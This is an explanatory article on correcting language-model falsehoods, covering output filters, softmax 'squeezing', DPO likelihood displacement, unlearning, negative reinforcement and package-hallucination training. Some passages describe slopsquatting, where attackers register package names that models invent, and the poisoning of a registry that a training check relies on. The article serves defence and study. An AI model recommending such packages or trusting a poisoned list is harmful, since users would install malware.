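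### When a filter helps, and how to test it

If a chatbot is accusing someone of murder, stopping the accusation today may matter more to them than a full correction in several months. A developer can add a name to a blocklist much faster than they can retrain and retest a model. Speed may also matter in court. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Adams accepted that Google's alleged failure to act on Starbuck's notices could help prove this.

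A working exact-match filter also blocks every reply that uses the listed wording on the routes it covers, a certainty that training doesn't offer. Suppose a model makes a false accusation in 1% of its replies about someone, and a million people ask about that person. About ten thousand of them will see the accusation. If training cuts the rate to 0.01%, about a hundred still will. The filter also leaves the model's probabilities on other questions unchanged, whereas changing the weights risks shifting them.

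To find out which products the filter covers, the developer should ask the same questions through each one that uses the model, including phone apps, voice features and the interface for other companies' software. For speech, the filter has to check the model's text before the program turns it into sound. If it checks a transcript of the user's spoken question instead, it can miss a name that is misspelled in the transcript.

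The developer should then reword the questions. Starbuck's example suggests describing the person by something they did, letting the chatbot supply the name, and then asking a follow-up question. Nicknames, misspellings, other date formats and other languages are also worth trying. A filter that looks for "3 July" will miss the Spanish "3 de julio", and a Russian reply may spell the person's name in Cyrillic letters. Running all these questions with the filter switched off shows what any remaining gap would let through, and provides a baseline if the developer later changes the weights.

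A filter also removes true information, and the developer should measure how much. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies about one person contain a false accusation, and 40 of those use words on the filter's list. The filter stops those 40 and misses ten. It may also block replies that deny the accusation, because a denial often uses the same words. A filter on the person's name stops all 50 false replies, but if every reply contains the name, it also removes the other 950, or 19 for each false one. Each correct answer it removes lowers the product's accuracy.

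The person the filter protects may not want refusals in place of falsehoods. Starbuck's complaint says he had hoped to negotiate a correction with Meta that would not permanently remove him from its AI platforms. He argues that the refusals harmed him further, because users who saw them would wonder what he had done to get his name banned.

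## Training against a wrong answer: where the probability goes

Training against the false answer changes the model's weights, so it affects every product that runs the new version, whereas a filter protects users only where a developer has installed it. But the probability that the false answer loses has to go to other answers, and the simplest kind of training doesn't specify which.

### One step against one answer

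Call the wrong answer A and its logit z_A. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(A) = z_A − log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If A's own logit rises slightly, log p(A) rises by 1 − p(A) times that amount. If the logit of another answer j rises, log p(A) falls by p(j) times that amount. To lower log p(A), the training program moves each logit the opposite way, scaled by a step size η that the developer chooses:

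- A's logit changes by −η(1 − p(A)).
- The logit of every other answer j changes by +ηp(j).

So the likelier an alternative already is, the bigger the boost it gets. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the alternative is true.

Suppose a model chooses among four replies, and a developer trains against A with η = 2.

| Reply | Before | Logit change in the first step | After one step | After a second step against A |
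|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer A | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.30 | +0.6 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Correct answer C | 0.10 | +0.2 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | +0.2 | 0.125 | 0.08 |

After one step, a developer who checks only for A sees it fall from half of all replies to about a fifth. But the total probability of a falsehood has dropped only from 0.80 to 0.75, and B is now the usual reply. Deleting A and rescaling the rest would have brought the total down to 0.60. Training does worse because it increases B from three times as likely as C, the correct answer, to four and a half times as likely.

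The second step raises the total probability of a falsehood to 0.85, higher than before training began, and lowers the probability of C below its initial 0.10. Smaller steps give much the same result. With η = 0.5, six steps reduce A to 0.03 and raise B to 0.80.

Most answers contain several tokens, and the training program takes this step at each of them. When the model is almost certain of a token, such as "of" in "the third of July", 1 − p is close to zero and the direct effect is small. But if the false answer is "3 July" and the true one is "3 October", penalizing every token of "3 July" also lowers the probability of starting with "3", which makes the model less likely to give the true date.

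### What shared weights add

This calculation assumes that training can adjust each logit separately. In a real network, training changes only the weights, which all questions and answers share.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Yi Ren's doctoral thesis, breaks the effect of one training step into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, which drives the change, and the second is the softmax normalisation. The third is a similarity term, which measures how strongly a weight update on one piece of text changes the logits for another. The free-logit calculation leaves out this third factor.

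Ren fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on good answers and tracked the probabilities of different answers to 500 questions. As the model learned an answer, rewordings of it at first became more probable too, although the model had not trained on them. Their probability fell later, once the trained answer had most of the probability. Scrambled, ungrammatical versions became less probable throughout.

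Similarity should also matter when training pushes an answer down. A penalty on "3 July" may also lower the probability of "July 3rd", which helps the developer, but it may also change the model's answer about another person with a similar name. The four-answer example is therefore a guide to the direction of the change, but a developer has to measure its size on the actual model.

### The squeezing effect

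The table's last column shows probability shifting to the leading answer when training penalises an unlikely one. Ren's thesis calls this the squeezing effect. By the second step, A no longer leads, so the penalty shifts probability mostly to B.

The effect is most severe when one answer dominates. Suppose B has a probability of 0.90, A has 0.02, and C and "I don't know" have 0.04 each. One step against A with η = 2 raises B to 0.98 and cuts C, the correct answer, to 0.008, a fifth of its previous value. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, explain this through the normalisation. Lowering A's logit barely reduces the sum that softmax divides by, because A had so little probability to lose, while the large rise in B's logit increases that sum.

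A penalty on the leading answer can have the opposite effect and flatten the distribution. In the four-answer example, one small step with η = 0.5 lowers A from 0.50 to 0.41 and raises B from 0.30 to 0.37. The larger step in the table overshoots and leaves a new leader at 0.56. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this difference in *Beyond the Sampled Token*. It penalizes a wrong response more strongly at tokens that were the model's first choice and applies the ordinary penalty elsewhere.

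The distinction matters for developers who collect mistakes over time, because a list of falsehoods from last year's model will include many that the current one almost never produces. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, calls such examples "easy negatives" and traces the squeezing effect to them. Their training loss is already small, but the push against them can remain disproportionately large. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that softening the downward pressure on rejected answers markedly reduces squeezing. An easier precaution is to sample the current model first and drop the falsehoods it no longer produces.

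### Likelihood displacement in preference training

Developers often supply a better answer along with the bad one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The gap can widen even if both log-probabilities fall, as long as that of the rejected response falls faster. By 2024 several groups had seen this happen. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement and asked where the probability went.

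One simplified experiment trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each answer was one token. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most, so the model became more likely to agree even though both answers used in training expressed disagreement.

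Softmax alone cannot produce this result. Subtracting the two log-probabilities cancels the term for the sum over all tokens and leaves only the difference between the two logits. If each logit could change independently, a training step would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave that of "Yes" unchanged, so "No" would have to gain probability.

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, because every token's logit depends on the same internal vector. The model computes each logit by multiplying this vector, which represents the text so far, by the token's own vector. The training moves the internal vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". What the two words have in common largely cancels out of that difference. The remainder may have little to do with disagreement, and it can line up with the vector for "Yes".

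The squeezing effect can also contribute in longer responses. Once the preferred and rejected responses diverge, the later tokens of the rejected one follow text that the preferred one doesn't contain. At those positions, training penalizes the rejected token without providing a better one to replace it.

Razin and colleagues found the same problem in a more serious setting. They used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The most damaging training pairs were those whose preferred and rejected responses had the most similar internal vectors in the model. Removing these pairs prevented the drop and worked better than adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

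These experiments concerned opinions and refusals, but the results probably apply to facts too. A developer who trains a model to prefer "I'm not sure of the date" over "I'm not sure, perhaps 3 July" can't assume that the first response will become more likely, because the two are similar. It would be worth checking the preferred response's probability during training, as well as the gap between the two probabilities.

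### Unlearning a wrong answer

Unlearning is training meant to remove the influence of particular texts from a finished model. Its most basic method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the log-probability of each token in the unwanted answer, as in the four-answer example.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to apply unlearning to language models, and one of their three uses was removing hallucinations. They thought unlearning a wrong answer to one factual question was unlikely to affect the answers to others, because each question is specific. But they aimed only to stop wrong answers, which a model could do by learning to recognise a type of question and not answer it.

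They trained three models against false answers from HaluEval, a collection of questions with hallucinated answers, and held out a fifth of it for testing. To preserve the models' other abilities, they also trained them to keep their original behaviour on questions from TruthfulQA. The table shows the models' results on the held-out questions after gradient ascent. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that were clearly more similar to the false answer than to the correct one, and diversity is the share of tokens in the output that are unique.

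| Model | Hallucination rate before | After | Diversity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 60% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| OPT-2.7B | 55% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.5% | 8.5% | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The diversity scores show that most of the output was a single character repeated over and over. The hallucination rates alone suggest that the training carried over very well, because a row of blanks doesn't resemble the false answer and so counts as a success. But a user who sees those blanks isn't told that the model lacks the answer.

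The transfer was also narrower than "unseen questions" suggests, because those questions came from the same collection as the training questions. That collection was designed to mislead, while TruthfulQA's questions are more straightforward, and Yao and colleagues point out that a model can use this difference to tell the two sets apart. The models probably learned not to answer HaluEval-style questions rather than to recognize when they are likely to be wrong.

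A model can easily be trained to give a readable reply in place of the unwanted one. In their experiments on harmful requests, Yao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B to give a stock refusal. Diversity rose from 0.12 with gradient ascent alone to 0.86, and the rate of harmful replies stayed at 1%. They did not try this on the factual questions, where a model trained to say "I don't know" might also say it in response to questions it can answer correctly.

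In the same experiments, the loss on the harmful replies had risen above 60 after about 200 batches of training, which suggests thorough forgetting, but the model still wrote harmful replies. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then gradient ascent alone had also reduced its answers to normal questions to nonsense. A developer therefore has to read the model's replies to decide when to stop training, because the loss can rise this high long before the behaviour changes.

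### What models say after unlearning

Later methods try to stop before the damage. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the original model. If r is the ratio of the two, the loss for one answer is

L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, and so is the weight. With β = 1, the weight falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was, and it continues towards zero. Gradient ascent keeps the weight at 1 however rare the answer has become.

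In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at what models write after each unlearning method. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget a tenth of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating "always". The automatic scores for how much of the original answer survived were all zero, so this counted as a complete success on the benchmark.

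After unlearning with NPO, the model gave a fluent answer that still contained the original fact. Its answer changed from saying that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience to "She mainly writes in English." The fact remained even though the probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and a measure of overlapping wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. A false accusation could survive NPO in the same way.

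Li and colleagues attribute this to squeezing, in which the most probable alternatives to a sentence gain the most when that sentence loses probability. Those alternatives are often rewordings of it. To test this explanation, the researchers grouped the original model's possible responses by probability and tracked each group during training. Both methods at first raised the probability of the top group, which was also the closest in meaning to the target. Gradient ascent later made the whole distribution collapse, while under NPO the rewordings kept their gains.

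Li and colleagues penalise the rewordings too. One version of their method spreads the penalty over the model's most probable tokens at each position. Another has the model write several confident answers to the question and adds them to the material to be forgotten. They call these confident outputs the model's "beliefs", using the word more loosely than for answers that stay consistent under neutral questioning. When Llama 3.1 8B had to forget 5% of the material, the second version scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.53 for NPO. At 10%, the scores were 0.64 and 0.63.

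A developer who uses this remedy to suppress falsehoods risks penalising the correct answer too, since it may be among the model's confident answers to a factual question. The developer should first remove correct answers from the list of answers to penalise, which requires knowing them.

Unlearning also differs from correcting in a more basic way. The benchmark judges unlearning against a model retrained without the unwanted text, which scored 0.62 in the 5% test. Such a model has no information about the author, so it may guess. Even perfect unlearning of a wrong birthday would only replace a learned misconception with ignorance. Yao and colleagues mention an example from Eldan and Russinovich, who made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model could reply that he was an actor, a writer or a director.

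### Reinforcement learning on wrong answers alone

Penalties can work very well in mathematics, although the results so far make them look like a poor way to improve a model. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each of 7,500 problems eight times per round. They then separated the two halves of ordinary reinforcement learning by training one copy of the model only on its correct solutions and another only on its wrong ones.

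They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The results on the test problems of the MATH benchmark were:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with the standard method PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with rewards for correct solutions cut to a tenth | 76.6% | 96.7% |

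The copy trained only on its mistakes came within a point of the best result on a single attempt, and with 256 attempts it still solved as many problems as before. Training only on correct solutions made the model repeat the solutions it had already found and lose some of the others.

As in the four-answer example, each alternative's logit in this experiment rises in proportion to its current probability. Three differences help explain the better outcome.

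The first is that the program penalises whatever wrong answer the current model gives. In the four-answer example, the second step targeted A again, although B had become the usual reply. If it had targeted B, the total probability of a falsehood would have fallen to 0.61 and the probability of the correct answer would have risen to 0.19. A third step against A, by then the usual reply again, would have lowered the total to about 0.50. Each wrong answer regains some probability while the program penalises the other, but the correct answer becomes more likely at every step because it is never the target.

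Zhu and colleagues also multiply each logit change by the penalised token's current probability. The push against an answer therefore fades as the answer becomes rare, which limits squeezing. And the updates stop on problems the model no longer gets wrong.

Perhaps most important, the model already knew a good deal of mathematics. Before any of this training, it solved 63% of the problems on a single attempt and 97% at least once in 256 attempts, so the penalties had a correct answer to move probability towards. On the much harder AIME 2025 competition problems, where it started at 6.1%, training on mistakes alone raised its score only to 10.0%. The other methods did little better, reaching between 8.5% and 11.6%. Zhu and colleagues describe their approach as suited to models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family.

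Squeezing still occurs in this setting. Peng and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.2 3B while tracking the probabilities of the first, second and lower choices at each token. Training on wrong answers alone slowed the concentration of probability on the first choice but did not stop it. Their own method, which combines an extra penalty on wrong first choices with a softer reward for right ones, raised Qwen's average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks by 17.6 points over the untrained model and its pass@256 by 4.1 points. Because the method changes rewards and penalties together, these gains don't show how much the extra penalty contributed.

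Huo and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with both rewards and penalties. They found that longer training did not steadily increase the share of competition problems a model could solve within 128 attempts (pass@128), and they attribute this to squeezing. They added phases in which the model learns to imitate some of its own earlier attempts, with improbable ones favoured. On one competition benchmark, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@128 to 63.3%, 10 points above the standard method. The improvement fits their explanation but is indirect evidence, since keeping a wider range of attempts could help for other reasons.

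### Learning from near misses

Wrong answers can also teach a model to tell right from wrong, apart from any change in what it writes. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong ones. For "What can a flower become?", the first copy might learn "a fruit" and the second "a leaf". To answer a new multiple-choice question, they scored each option by

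score = log p(option | first copy) − log p(option | second copy)

and chose the highest. An option scores well if the copy trained on right answers finds it likely and the copy trained on wrong answers does not.

The original model chose correctly 60% of the time, and the copy trained on right answers 66%. Subtracting the second copy raised this to 81%. Most of the gain came within the first few hundred wrong examples, including nearly 15 points between 64 and 128 examples. The results were similar when Hamdan and Yuret used the original model in place of the first copy, so the correct examples contributed little.

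A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the science needed for over a thousand new questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but gave too much probability to answers that only sounded right. Training on correct answers hardly lowered the probability of these plausible mistakes. The copy trained on wrong answers learned to recognise such mistakes. It also gave correct answers a lower probability, even though its fine-tuning had included no correct answers.

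The second copy learned the most from plausible mistakes, or near misses. When the wrong examples were sentence endings from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", accuracy still reached about 70%. Some of the gain must come from something other than learning which scientific claims are false. For instance, the second copy might have learned how exam writers phrase wrong options, which wouldn't help in conversation.

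This also differs from suppression because the second copy became more likely to give wrong answers, and the scoring formula then used it as a detector. Hamdan and Yuret note that the combination can't easily generate text, but a developer could still use it to rank candidate replies before showing one to the user.

### When the correct answer gains

These results disagree less than they first appear to, because they start from different probabilities. With free logits and a small step against A, the change in the probability of the correct answer C is approximately

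ηp(C) × [p(A) + p(C) − Σp(k)²]

where the sum runs over all possible answers, including A and C. It is close to 1 when a single answer dominates and close to 0 when the model spreads its probability widely. C gains if A and C together have more probability than this sum, and the gain is proportional to the probability that C already has.

In the four-answer example, C gains at first because A and C have a combined probability of 0.60, which is more than the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.36. After the first step, their combined probability is 0.31 and the sum is 0.38, so the second step against A makes C less likely. If B has a probability of 0.90, the sum is about 0.81, and penalizing a rarer answer is very unlikely to make C more likely.

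If a model gives 0.60 to one wrong date, 0.30 to the right one and 0.10 to a third reply, a step with η = 2 against the wrong date raises the right one to 0.58. The same step in the four-answer example raised C only from 0.10 to 0.125. The step would also help little if the model guessed uniformly among 365 dates, since even ruling out one wrong date altogether would raise the right one only from 1/365 to 1/364.

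Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, proved a more general version for reinforcement learning, which reduces to the same condition when the program penalises one wrong answer and only one answer is correct. Their theorem splits the change in the total probability of correct answers into three parts. Rewarding sampled correct answers always increases that total. Penalising sampled wrong answers also increases it, in proportion to the probability that correct answers already have. The third part comes from unsampled answers and can reverse the gain. If most of the sampled answers were wrong, the update raises the probability of every unsampled answer, including any popular wrong answer that the program missed.

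Drawing more samples reduces that danger. When the program draws N samples, an answer with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N on average to the third part. For a wrong answer with p = 0.30, this is 0.063 with one sample and 0.0003 with 16. Liu, Lu and colleagues tested larger samples on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 samples per question. Its mathematics scores began to rise again with 512 samples. The program also rewarded correct answers, so the experiment supports the theory about sampling but doesn't show what penalties achieve alone.

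Before training, a developer can estimate these probabilities from the repeated samples and rewordings used to diagnose the falsehood. If the correct answer turns up in thirty of a hundred replies, penalizing the wrong ones has a good chance of making it the usual reply, provided the developer keeps resampling during training and targets whichever wrong answer is currently most common. If it turns up only once or twice, the developer should also train on the correct answer.

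If the correct answer never appears in the model's outputs, penalizing a wrong answer can do little except move probability to other wrong answers or to "I don't know". "I don't know" gains only in proportion to the probability it already has, which is small in a model that leans towards answering. When the possible wrong answers are almost endless, as with invented names for software packages, another can always replace the one penalized. The developer then has to give the model the correct fact or reward it for saying that it doesn't know.

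## A test on invented software packages

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Python programmers install them by name from a public registry called PyPI. Language models that help with programming often recommend packages, some of which don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts to each of five recent models and found that they invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers.

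Invented package names are dangerous because anyone with an email address can register an unused name. If an attacker uploads malware under a name that models tend to invent, people who follow a model's advice will install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

Package names also make the effects of suppression easier to see. A program can check every recommended name against the registry, so it will detect when a model stops recommending one invented package and starts recommending another. Spracklen, Koushanfar and Aghazadeh (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, used such a check both to train and to test two open DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters.

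### The training loop

Training started from 20 requests for Python code, such as a program that restores blurry photographs of faces. The researchers picked requests for which the original model named at least one real package and at least one invented one. The training then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes code for each request and answers two follow-up questions: which packages the code requires, and which would be useful for the task. The program collects five samples per request.
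2. The program looks up each package name in a saved copy of the PyPI list. It marks every token as part of a real name, part of an invented name, or neither.
3. The model trains on these samples for several passes.
4. If a request no longer produces invented names, or has been in use for five rounds, the program rewords it so that it calls for different code but similar packages.

The training loss has one term for each kind of token:

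L = 1.00 × L_real + 1.25 × L_invented + 1.00 × L_other

L_real is the usual −log p penalty, which makes the real names more likely. L_invented is the loss from negative preference optimization, which makes the invented names less likely. L_other applies −log p to all other tokens, including commas and ordinary words, to keep the rest of the model's language steady. An early version applied no loss to those tokens, and the model became incoherent and repeated itself endlessly.

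Marking individual tokens matters because one answer can name both real and invented packages. If a model recommends the real plotting package matplotlib alongside an invented "quickplot", a penalty on the whole answer would make both names less likely.

Because the program keeps sampling the current model, it can catch an invented name that replaces an earlier one. Reinforcing real names also counters the squeezing effect by shifting the lost probability to those names. The program reinforces only real names that the model has produced itself, and the model receives no list of suitable packages.

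### Results

The table shows the share of package names that the models invented when Spracklen and colleagues tested them on prompts outside the training set. The coding score is the percentage of problems a model solved on its first attempt, averaged across four benchmarks. Partial model collapse, one of the rival methods, repeatedly trains a model on a selection of its own answers.

| Training | Invented names, 7B | Coding score, 7B | Invented names, 16B | Coding score, 16B |
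|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 67.0 | 27.75% | 77.4 |
| Negative preference optimization | 14.17% | 66.1 | 17.58% | 76.2 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.84% | 51.7 | 16.66% | 67.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.75% | 77.4 |
| Full method | 2.56% | 68.6 | 6.13% | 73.2 |
| Full procedure, reinforcement only | 12.06% | 68.1 | 24.08% | 64.0 |
| Full procedure, suppression only | 12.42% | 68.7 | 7.11% | 62.0 |

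On the 7B model, the full method cut the share of invented package names by 88%, to 2.56%, without lowering the average coding score. That share includes any new inventions, so the model did not simply replace its old falsehoods with new ones. Some of the remaining inventions could still be new, because the rate doesn't separate them from old ones.

Gradient ascent left coding ability intact in this test, although it had reduced Yao and colleagues' models to repeating a single character. Spracklen and colleagues applied it only to the tokens of invented names and stopped after ten passes, which probably helped.

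The 16B model's improvement came with a larger loss of coding ability. Its average coding score fell by 4.2 points, and its score on HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks, fell by almost eight. Spracklen and colleagues suspect the cause is the model's design, which sends each token through only part of the network and so spreads the training signal unevenly. They did not test this explanation.

The comparison somewhat favours the full method because, on the 7B model, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization each used a single batch of samples and a fifth of the full method's learning rate (step size). Another run of the full method with slightly different settings achieved an 81% reduction.

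In one example, the prompt asked how to write a fast web framework that supports both WSGI and ASGI, two standards for connecting web servers to Python programs. At first the model gave high probabilities to "wsgi" and "asgi" as package names, though they are the names of the standards. During training both probabilities fell towards zero, while those of two real package names, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose from near zero to near one. But one of the 20 training requests also asked for a fast framework that combines ASGI and WSGI, so the example is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar requests.

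### Which parts did the work

The 7B model still invented about 12% of package names after training with either suppression or reinforcement alone, compared with 2.56% after training with both. Spracklen and colleagues conclude that the model needs both signals. However, the runs with only one signal used a fifth of the full method's learning rate and at most half as many passes over each batch, so weaker training could explain part of the gap.

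The 16B results are consistent with this. Suppression alone reduced invented names to 7.11%, nearly as low as the full method's 6.13%, but the model's coding score fell by more than 15 points. Reinforcement may have protected the model's other abilities in the full method, but the lower learning rate may have done so too, since suppression alone used a rate two and a half times as high.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, give clearer evidence that both parts matter. Their method, BOUND, also reinforces real names, suppresses invented ones and limits other changes. They trained three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and then removed one part of the method at a time. The averages on unseen prompts were:

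| Version of BOUND | Invented share of names | Answers with at least one real package |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15% | 82% |
| Without reinforcement | 3% | 15% |
| Without suppression | 56% | 45% |

Without reinforcement, the models mostly stopped recommending packages. One of them, Qwen3, named none and so got a perfect score of 0% for invented names. Without suppression, the models invented a larger share of names than the roughly 44% they had invented before any training. This may be because invented names resemble real ones and the model uses shared weights for both, so making real names more likely can make invented ones more likely too.

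Rewording the training requests greatly reduced the rate of invented names in *LLM Ghostbusters*. After training on the original 20 requests alone, 12.7% of names on unseen prompts were still invented (the paper also gives 10.7%). Six rounds of rewording lowered the rate to 3.9%, but with ten rounds it was 6.3%. A model trained on fixed requests evidently learns, in part, how to answer those particular requests, and rewording helped it learn something more general. However, the paper describes its test prompts as unseen variations, so they are a weak test of how the model handles entirely new subjects.

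The share of invented names also varied with the number of passes over each batch of samples. When the program drew new samples after every pass, 13.8% of names were still invented. The rate was 4.0% with 14 passes per batch and 5.7% with 20. The model apparently needs several passes to learn from each batch.

### What the rate leaves out

A model can also lower its share of invented names by recommending fewer packages. Suppose it names eight real packages and two invented ones before training, and only two very popular real ones afterward. The share of invented names drops from 20% to zero, but the user loses six real suggestions. Spracklen and colleagues do not report how many names their models gave before and after training.

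To catch this, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, also scored usefulness. They compared each model's recommendations with a set of real packages whose descriptions resembled the task, and gave an empty answer a score of zero. This also helps with a second problem: a real package may be no use for the job. For instance, "wsgiref", one of the two names that gained in the web framework example, comes with Python, so a user doesn't need to install it.

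A bigger concern is that *LLM Ghostbusters* measured only the names that models listed in reply to the two follow-up questions. Programs that the models write may still try to load invented packages, so the results may overstate the improvement. BOUND, which also trained on lists of recommendations, reduced the rate of invented names from 44.2% to 15.3% on unseen list prompts, but only from 33.4% to 22.0% in installation commands and from 26.2% to 22.8% in generated code.

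Training also changed the model's behaviour outside package recommendations. Spracklen and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which is zero when a model's token probabilities match the original's and grows as they move apart. For the 7B model, it was 1.42 on package questions, 0.99 on general instructions and 0.08 on code. The divergence on general instructions was more than two thirds of that on package questions and about 15 times what gradient ascent produced, though the researchers emphasise how small it was on code. The coding benchmarks can't show whether the model's answers to general instructions got better or worse.

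The test should also check real packages with names similar to the invented ones. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models he tested produced, and 54 of them were a single edit away from a registered name. Suppressing an invented name could therefore make the model less likely to produce the real name it resembles.

### How reliable the registry is

Checking a name against a list is easy, but the check can count real names as inventions. Some Python modules come with the language and need no separate package. When Djire and colleagues counted those modules as inventions, the measured rate of invented names for Python rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov found no such cases in his own data, but other corrections lowered his earlier rates by about a fifth. Most of the names he removed were correct in code but differed from the name used for installation. For example, a program loads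 "yaml" after the user installs PyYAML. A training program that makes mistakes like these penalises the model for correct answers.

Attackers can corrupt the list as well. Spracklen points out in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, that a malicious package is on the master list as soon as someone publishes it. A training program that consults the list afterwards would mark the name as real and make the model recommend it more often. Such attacks seem rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, people registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. BOUND reduces the risk by accepting only packages that had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff.

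### How far the result carries over

Invented package names are easier to check than most falsehoods. Package questions also tend to have several acceptable answers, and Spracklen and colleagues chose requests for which the model already knew at least one real package. A private person's birthday has only one correct answer, so the same loop would have nothing to reinforce unless the model sometimes produced that date.

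The evidence also comes from only two small models in one family, trained using 20 requests that the researchers selected because they produced many invented names. The newer models in Churilov's study invent far fewer names to begin with, and nobody has shown how much this training would improve them or weaken their other abilities.

Spracklen and colleagues did not measure abstention. When no suitable package exists, the best reply is to say so, but their training did not specifically reward that. The method in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025), by contrast, is meant to discourage invented replies during unlearning.

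The experiment also did not test honesty. The model may no longer recommend "wsgi" but still consistently say, when asked neutrally, that a package with that name exists.

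## Writing in the correct fact: knowledge editing and related facts

Rewards and penalties can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes gives it. If DeepSeek-V3 never produces Kalai's real birthday, a developer who knows the date can try to write it into the model, a technique researchers call knowledge editing. They describe a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Adam Kalai, date of birth, 3 July). The edit would keep the subject and relation and replace the object with the right date.

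Even if the edited model answers the original question correctly, it may give the old answer when the question is reworded, contradict itself on related facts, or get something wrong that it used to get right, such as where Kalai works.

Weight-editing methods use a single sentence stating the fact to compute a change to a few selected weight matrices. A developer can instead fine-tune the model on thousands of documents that treat the fact as true, and let training determine which weights change. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and supply the fact in the prompt or from a separate memory.

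### How a weight edit works

ROME, a well-known weight-editing method, and its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat some of the network's MLP sublayers as lookup tables. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, explain the idea. Reading a subject's name produces a pattern of activations, called the key. The sublayer multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a value, which later layers turn into an answer. An edit then takes four steps:

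1. Find the layers that matter. In causal tracing, a researcher swaps a layer's activations for those from another input and measures how much the answer changes. The layers where swapping changes it most are the ones to edit.
2. Record the key k at the end of the subject's name. The current weights W turn it into the value Wk.
3. Search for a value v that makes the new object likely. An optimiser adjusts v to lower −log p(new object) and leaves the weights as they are.
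4. Change the weights by an amount Δ, so that (W + Δ)k = v.

The smallest change that does this is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

The edit also adds (k′·k)/(k·k) times v − Wk to the value of every other fact whose key k′ overlaps with k. Cosine similarity measures the overlap. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the keys are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the other fact's value moves 80% as far as the edited one, in the same direction.

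Editing one fact especially risks changing other facts about the same subject. Models process text from left to right, so by the end of the name, a model has processed the same text in "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks". The key is the same in both, so an edit to his citizenship makes the same change when someone asks about his language. Later layers have to limit the effect of that change to citizenship. If the relation comes first, as in "The mother of Prince is", the keys can differ.

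AlphaEdit tries to limit the damage by choosing a Δ that has no effect on a list of keys to preserve. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, prove that this protection restricts the edit. If B is the maximum strength of the change and d is the highest cosine similarity between k and any preserved key, then

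‖v − Wk‖ ≤ B‖k‖√(1 − d²)

At d = 0.8, the edit can move the value only 60% as far as it could if the keys had nothing in common. At d = 1 it can't move the value at all, so a developer can't fully protect a fact that shares its key with the one being edited.

### RippleEdits

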